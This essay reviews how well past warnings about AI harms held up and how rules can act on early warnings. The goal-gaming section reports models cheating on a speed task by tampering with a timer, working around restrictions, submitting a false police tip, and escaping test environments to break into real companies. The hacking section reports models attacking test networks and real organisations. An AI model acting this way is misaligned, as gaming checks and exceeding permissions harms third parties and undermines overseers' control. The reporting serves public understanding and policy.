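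Nobody has found a deepfake that affected the 2020 result. The tools became cheap and convincing only after 2022, in time for 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms that year. Meta had an interest in a low number, but independent researchers also found little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought ordinary editing could have produced most of the deceptive ones as cheaply.

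A few fakes closely matched Chesney and Citron's scenario. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing vote-rigging spread online. His party had been in a close race and lost, but there is no good evidence that the recording made the difference. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote.

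Deepfakes did far more damage outside politics. The security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and found that 96 percent were pornographic. In a 2025 survey of young Americans by the charity Thorn, about one in eight teenagers said they knew someone who had been targeted with fake nude images. Early in 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

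Criminals also use deepfakes to steal. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million. This was roughly 4 percent of all losses reported to it, though victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

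Chesney and Citron had listed sexual exploitation and fraud among the dangers, so specialists didn't miss these harms. They also predicted a "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss genuine evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely said that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's rally. The mistake was in emphasis, because most of the political discussion was about voters even though women were already the main victims by the 2019 hearing.

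### Machine-written disinformation

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but at first published only the smallest version. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains why and lists the feared misuses: fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released four sizes over nine months, which gave it time to study the risks with outside partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release started a debate among researchers, some of whom still recommend the method.

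By November 2019 OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-2 itself looks like a false alarm, and the delayed release doesn't seem to be why so little harm occurred. Two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, trained with about $50,000 of computing, and no wave of fake news followed. A similar delay would have been hard to maintain for a more dangerous system. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the model after 12 days.

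The warning fits later models much better. Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed more than 8,000 Americans either propaganda from real foreign campaigns, articles that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written on the same themes, or nothing. About 24 percent of those who read nothing agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the real propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had identified 49 sites filled mostly with AI-written articles by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later.

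Many of those sites exist to earn advertising money rather than to persuade readers. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, but it thought the models had not helped any of them gain much of an audience. Getting people to read the posts was harder than writing them, as it was with the Russian accounts of 2016.

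The 2019 discussion was about text that people would read, not chatbots that could argue with them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with chatbots. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a written message did, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants were paid volunteers, so the experiments show how much chatbots can change the opinions of people who keep talking to them, but not how often this happens outside the study.

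### AI-aided hacking

Brundage and colleagues based their 2018 report on a workshop at Oxford the year before. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and expected AI to change attacks in several ways:

- Cheaper attacks would bring in more attackers, who would strike more often and at more targets.
- Criminals would no longer have to choose between many crude attacks and a few careful ones. A personally tailored deceptive email takes human effort, and AI would supply it.
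- AI would make new attacks possible, such as automated hacking and impersonation with artificial voices.

The warning about email came true roughly on time. In a small 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. Fully automated, personalised emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. Generic emails got 12 percent to click.

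Automated hacking took longer. The five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, or in mid-2024 with the 30 percent allowance that Fye and colleagues gave forecasters. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic (2026), which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that the main risk comes less from AI finding new weaknesses than from attackers working faster, on more targets and with fewer resources at every stage. This is very close to what Brundage and colleagues forecast.

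The clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds imitation company networks for models to try to break into. In April 2026, a model finished AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Less than eight months later, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network with no deliberate way in.

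| Model | Result on the hardest range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The table's figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months on the range with a security firm, and its chief executive wrote that it had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

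AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into, and the public versions of the models refuse many requests to attack networks. The results show that the predicted ability exists, but they don't measure the damage it has done. Brundage and colleagues also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. That is still unsettled, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

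### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. Someone who typed that they were unhappy might be asked how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum expected people to see that the program understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

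In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was appalled that some psychiatrists wanted to offer such programs as treatment. He objected on practical grounds and also on moral ones, since he thought some jobs, including a therapist's, should be done by a human being even if a machine could do them.

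For decades, few people had a chatbot good enough to depend on. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, each figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The suicide figure can't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because about 5 percent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in any year and some would mention them to a chatbot.

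In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to depend on it and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in November. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle cases brought by several families, including the family of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

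Neither filing a lawsuit nor settling one establishes the facts. The best research has the same weakness as the research on social media. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that companies' design choices, as well as users' beliefs, determine how much emotional importance people give a chatbot.

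The attachment Weizenbaum described is well documented. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model from ChatGPT, and so many users complained of losing a friend that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Weizenbaum didn't foresee that companies would compete for users' time, or that teenagers would be among the worst affected. He also didn't say when it would happen, so he gets less credit than someone who did.

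### Systems that game their goals or exceed their instructions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, was about accidents, which it illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera, an example of "reward hacking". A robot rewarded only for moving a box quickly may knock over a vase that nobody told it to protect. The paper also covered robots that take dangerous actions while learning, robots that meet conditions unlike their training, and the difficulty of supervising a system that does too much for a person to check.

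An example of reward hacking appeared later in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Much more capable models do similar things. In 2025 the testing organisation METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, and the model cheated in all 21 attempts, sometimes by tampering with the timer.

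Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes problems closer to the broken vase. The company found Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on other people's servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

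In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and says their effects were minimal.

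Earlier incidents in 2026 were more serious. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown weakness and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from a security test and broken into real organisations' systems. The review missed some records, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

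The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, so human error caused part of the harm. Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to do damage "in the narrow pursuit of a task". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had warned in 2016 that AI systems could fail in unfamiliar conditions and could cause damage while pursuing a task, as when a cleaning robot breaks a vase.

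The four cases found in Anthropic's very large search suggest that serious incidents are rare. AISI gave another model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two rates aren't comparable, since most of Anthropic's records came from other kinds of work and in many the model had no chance to reach anyone. But the AISI figure shows that the behaviour is common under some conditions.

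### Scoring the five warnings

| Warning | Area of life | Mechanism | Victims | Size | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes swing elections (2018–19) | Mostly wrong | Right | Mostly wrong | Too large | Too early | False alarm for the elections people had in mind |
| GPT-2 floods the world with fake text (2019) | Right | Right | Right | Too large | Too early | False alarm for GPT-2, partial hit for later models |
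| AI makes hacking cheaper and more common (2018) | Right | Right | Right | Not given | Late for automated hacking | Hit |
| People form deluded attachments to chatbots (1976) | Right | Right | Partly right | Not given | Not given | Hit, though no date |
| AI systems game goals and cause side effects (2016) | Not given | Right | Not given | Not given | Not given | Hit, with little damage so far |

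The AI warnings were most accurate about mechanism, unlike the internet warnings, which named the right dangers but were wrong about how they would happen. All five AI warnings came from people who had seen at least a crude version of what they feared. Weizenbaum had built ELIZA, OpenAI had built GPT-2, and deepfakes had been online for months before the warning about them.

These warnings left out some later harms. Since 2023, lawyers in many countries have submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up, and researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 700 court decisions involving such citations by the end of 2025. GPT-2's critics had worried about deliberate use of false text, but hardly anyone had expected professionals to believe it.

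### Unemployment, loss of control and extinction

Brundage and colleagues deliberately left mass unemployment out of their report, but others had predicted it. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. There has been no large effect on employment or economic output so far, but the second decade doesn't end until 2033, so it is too early to judge the warning.

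Narrower job forecasts can be checked sooner. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would now be badly short of radiologists. Hinton has since admitted that his forecast was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall.

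Warnings about loss of control are older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer ones, and that people would be safe only if the first machine stayed docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a sceptical review, *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds the same chain in recent predictions of extinction: an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence with lethally wrong aims. As with grey goo, the risk is the product of the chances of each step. Three steps at 50 percent each would give 12.5 percent, and three at 10 percent would give 0.1 percent. In one survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

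The years since ChatGPT's release are a weak test of such figures. Suppose that in late 2022 someone had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, spread evenly over 50 years. Four years without one would lower the chance only to 9.3 percent (0.092 ÷ 0.992). If the 10 percent had covered only the next five years, the same four years would lower it to 2.2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.92). Most people who give these warnings also expect the danger to grow as AI improves, which would make the early years count for even less. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes the warnings very hard to refute.

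A prediction of human extinction can never be scored as a hit, because nobody would be left to record it. It can only be undecided, a false alarm or a prevented harm. Near misses offer some evidence about loss of control. In 2026 AI systems left their test environments and broke into real companies, a scenario some people had dismissed as science fiction. But people could still switch these systems off, and the models were carrying out their assigned tasks, though badly. The incidents make a serious loss of control more plausible but don't show that it is likely.

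### Whether AI talk is mere hype

The newsletter Understanding AI reports that a speaker at a conference in Berkeley believed superintelligent AI would kill everyone, while sceptics elsewhere think AI is practically useless. People who call AI "hype" may mean that it doesn't work as promised, that it won't change the economy much, or that its dangers are invented. Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others.

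The argument that AI is overhyped begins with its record of failed forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, has collected decades of examples. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985. I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent" machine would probably exist by 2000. The site lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI forecasts fail.

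Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about what a system can do that lacks good empirical or theoretical support. Her main example is the self-driving car, which Elon Musk called almost "a solved problem" in 2015. She blames researchers as well as salesmen. Researchers test systems on tidy datasets and describe high scores as "understanding" or "reasoning", and investors reward whoever makes the boldest claim. People then get hurt when a hospital or a welfare office relies on a system that doesn't work.

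Others see AI hype as a financial strategy. Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, compare AI companies with WeWork, the office-rental firm whose value fell from $47 billion to $360.9 million in four years. They argue that talk of catastrophe brings the companies even more attention and investment, a point close to Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* adds that the biggest promise, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, has no agreed definition or fixed date. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but without a definition or a date, this promise can't be shown to have failed.

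That last argument is a good one about the final promise, but companies and forecasters have also made many smaller predictions with dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to treat their "six months" as six to 18.

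| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd, 2025) | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, 2025) | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
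| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

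Todd is not a neutral judge, since he has argued for years that powerful AI could come soon and he chose which forecasts to score. The enthusiasts' record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would soon write 90 percent of code.

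The two counts mostly agree once you account for which predictions each one includes. The Ledger tracks the most prominent predictions, which come disproportionately from company leaders, and it marks late forecasts as missed. Todd found the same people too optimistic, but only by months. Self-driving cars followed a similar pattern with a longer delay. Musk's 2015 prediction was wrong, and so was a 2022 article, cited by Thais, that said such cars were "going nowhere". By the end of 2025, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week.

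The claim that AI doesn't work as promised has held up badly since 2024, and sceptics should have to answer for their forecasts too. The claim about the economy has held up much better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their view that even a very capable technology takes decades to change how people work, as electricity did. They write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and warn readers against adopting their view just because one new model disappointed them. Todd's scoring doesn't count against them, since he also found no large effects on jobs or output. Investors may still lose a great deal of money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds real breakthroughs alongside inflated valuations and companies that exaggerate their use of AI, as in the dotcom boom.

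Forecasting what AI will be able to do is only part of warning about its harms. People were late to expect automated hacking because they underestimated AI, but AI's progress in mathematics is little evidence of whether chatbots harm lonely teenagers, so each warning still needs its own evidence.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023, an editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. A few weeks earlier, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The editorial repeated Nordmann's argument about attention and, like Nordmann, offered little evidence that concern for one risk reduces concern for another. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, defends studying unlikely but enormous disasters.

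Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The experiments took place between February and June 2024:

1. They took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines in one style, so that only the content differed.
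2. Each participant read five stories about AI causing a catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none.
3. Everyone then rated various outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Stories about catastrophe made people more worried about it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same stories affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the stories had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

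| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

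Only one of the six changes is in the direction the distraction argument predicts, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures for that experiment are compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which rules out a large distraction effect on that measure but not a small one. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

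The experiments measured what people thought a few minutes after reading five headlines. They can't show the effects of years of coverage, or the effects on a government office with ten staff and one budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point, and cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Ministers have limited time to divide between issues, even if readers can worry about several at once.

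One version of the argument concerns money rather than attention. It holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step. Investment and fear did rise together after 2022, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if fear did bring in money, that would not show that the money came at the expense of work on present harms, and companies have reasons to fix the harms that embarrass them.

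Fear of extinction may be a poor way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting action. People avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Concern rose more in response to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health, so campaigners who worry most about extinction may do better by talking about these nearer harms.

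## How rules can use early warnings

Legislators are already writing laws about AI before anyone knows whether most of the warnings about it are right. If they wait for clear evidence, the technology may by then be too hard to change. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### The Collingridge dilemma

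People can easily change a young technology, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes Collingridge as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the smog, whole cities depended on cars.

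Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to prefer correctable decisions, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it at little expense. He wanted them to keep several technologies available, build many small units instead of a few huge ones, and avoid projects that take years to finish and need special infrastructure. On these grounds he criticised tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

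How easily an AI model can be changed or withdrawn depends on how the company releases it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it within hours. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, people can keep copies forever, and nobody can reverse the release.

Collingridge advised making technology easy to correct, but Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that this costs money. Developers have limited money for finding and fixing errors, so they have to estimate how bad the errors might be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible. Croy replies that people are rarely completely ignorant. For example, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

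The record since 1980 supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many pollutants well because new machines tend to do harm in familiar ways: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Control has been harder where scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, where the harm depended on people's behaviour, or where one name covered many different things. The article puts AI in the last group. Social media's harms depend on behaviour, and *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean et al., 2024) calls it the prime example of a technology whose side effects were hard to predict before wide use.

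### When to act on a warning

A legislator with some idea of the chances can use a simple rule. Act on a warning if

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance that the warning is true, e is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, L is the loss if the harm occurs and nobody acts, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits it delays.

Suppose a warning describes a harm that would cost $100 billion, and a $10 billion measure would prevent 30 percent of it. The measure would save $30 billion if the warning is true, so it is worth taking if the probability that the warning is true is above one in three. A legislator who knew only that Mazur judged 58 percent of health warnings valid would take the measure, because the expected saving is 0.58 × $30 billion, or $17.4 billion. If the measure cost $20 billion, the threshold would be two in three and the same legislator would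 not take it.

An accurate warning about a technology can still lead to an ineffective rule. The senators who passed the Communications Decency Act were right that the internet would expose children to sexual harm, but their bans would have done almost nothing about sextortion.

The table shows how the threshold moves when one thing changes.

| Case | Change | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | None | 33 percent |
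| The harm costs 10 a year, and people can't undo it for 40 years instead of 10 | L rises to 400 | 8 percent |
| The measure targets the wrong mechanism | e falls to 0.05 | Never |
| A review after two years ends the measure if the warning was false | A mistake costs 2 instead of 10 | 9 percent |

The last row quantifies Collingridge's advice. The measure gains 20 (30 − 10) if the warning is true and loses 2 if it is false. If p is the probability that the warning is true, the expected gain and loss are equal when 20p = 2(1 − p), or p = 1/11. A legislator can therefore act on much weaker evidence when a law is easy to repeal, provided that someone checks whether the warning was true and repeals the law if it was not.

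Waiting can be better than acting even when p is above the threshold. In the basic case with p at 40 percent, acting now has an expected gain of 0.4 × 30 − 10, or 2. Suppose instead that a year of research would show whether the warning is true, and that the measure would still prevent 25 percent of the harm after the delay. The legislator would then pay for the measure only if it was needed, and the expected gain would be 0.4 × (25 − 10), or 6. But if people came to depend on the technology during that year, so that the measure could prevent only 15 percent, waiting would gain no more than acting at once. This also assumes that the research gives an answer, and research still hasn't settled whether paediatricians were right to warn about "Facebook depression" fifteen years ago.

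The least reliable number is usually p, the probability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can estimate a probability properly only from many similar past events, as car insurers do, or from an exact model, as poker players do. They say neither exists for an AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

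This is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of p, but legislators still have to choose, and one who rejects the measure in the basic case is acting as though p were below one in three. It is more useful to look for measures where every plausible p leads to the same decision. If estimates run from 3 to 60 percent, people will keep disagreeing about a measure with a threshold of 33 percent. A measure that costs 0.1 and prevents 5 percent of the harm has a threshold of 2 percent, so even people who put p at 3 percent should accept it.

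Rule-makers also need cost estimates. Companies know the most about what a rule would cost them, but they also gain the most from overstating it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

### Rules written early and rules written late

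The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, so it didn't fit these categories. The draft also required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine, but this doesn't prevent attachment, because people who grow attached to ChatGPT already know it is a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary knew about ELIZA.

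Lawmakers rewrote the draft after ChatGPT appeared. The final law, in force since August 2024, adds duties for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading American models even though its training took only about a third of that number, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. The threshold was therefore another early guess that became outdated, but this time lawmakers had allowed for that by letting the Commission change the number or classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

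Narayanan and Kapoor worry that early rules freeze categories like these. They argue that a "high-risk" label for all of hiring or insurance covers both software that rejects applicants and software that only reads scanned forms. The final Act partly deals with this by exempting systems that perform narrow procedural tasks.

The Act was also late. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. The rules for high-risk uses were due the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. That would be more than six years after the Act was drafted, and employers would have been buying high-risk systems throughout that time.

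Crypto gives a cleaner comparison, because several governments wrote rules before the crashes of 2022. After the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox failed, Japan required exchanges, starting in April 2017, to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. The law still let exchanges keep coins on computers connected to the internet, and in January 2018 thieves took about $530 million in coins that Coincheck had stored this way. Japan later required exchanges to hold nearly all customers' coins offline. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its Japanese customers could start withdrawing their money the following February, while most other customers waited until 2025.

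New York began licensing crypto companies in 2015, and several left the state to avoid the cost. FTX never got a licence, so New Yorkers could not open accounts with its American exchange. The rules didn't protect everyone. Thousands of New Yorkers had lent coins through a programme run by Gemini, a company the state regulated, and when the borrower failed they had to wait until 2024 to get their coins back.

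Other governments were slower. The EU proposed its crypto law in 2020 and adopted it in 2023. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to hold reserves, which rules out a design like TerraUSD's, but it doesn't cover crypto lending. Lawmakers asked for a report on that instead. The United States passed its first major federal crypto law in July 2025. That law also deals mainly with stablecoins, so it would have done little for FTX's customers.

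Japan's and New York's cryptocurrency regulations worked best where they applied an old rule for brokers, that a firm must not use its customers' money as its own. Both adopted the rule after one exchange failed, and it didn't depend on how blockchains would develop. When the EU drafted its AI Act in 2021, it had no comparable chatbot failure to study.

### Measures that don't depend on guessing the harm

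Some measures help whichever warning turns out to be true. Suppose there are five possible harms, each with a 10 percent chance of happening and a loss of 100 if it does. A measure that costs 10 and prevents 30 percent of the loss from one harm has an expected saving of 3, so it isn't worth taking. A general measure that prevents 5 percent of the loss from each harm has an expected saving of 2.5 (5 × 0.1 × 5), so it is worth taking if it costs less than that.

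Narayanan and Kapoor call measures such as incident reporting and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers "no regret" policies. Three American states have recently adopted some of these measures for companies that develop the most advanced AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

**Incident reporting.** California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The best evidence that reporting helps comes from aviation. American airlines, regulators and unions began pooling safety data in the late 1990s, and the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by about 83 percent in ten years, though better aircraft and training also contributed. A duty to report achieves little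 without enforcement, and most gene therapy researchers ignored their reporting duty before Jesse Gelsinger's death.

Lawmakers also have to guess which harms will occur when they define a reportable incident. California's law mostly covers events that cause death or injury, or that show a much greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that state laws may be poorly equipped for such events and that the European duty also has important limits. It cites two other incidents from 2026, involving the software distribution service RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, as signs that serious cases could go unreported. A rule that also covered near misses would depend less on what lawmakers foresaw when they wrote it.

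**Outside audits.** From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first American state to do so. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested ways to make audits more honest in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois will probably learn more from its audits if developers can't pick a lenient auditor.

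The UN's investigators in Myanmar lacked data from Facebook, and the company's 2019 findings about groomers on Instagram stayed private until 2025. The EU now requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps when a company doesn't want to share what it knows.

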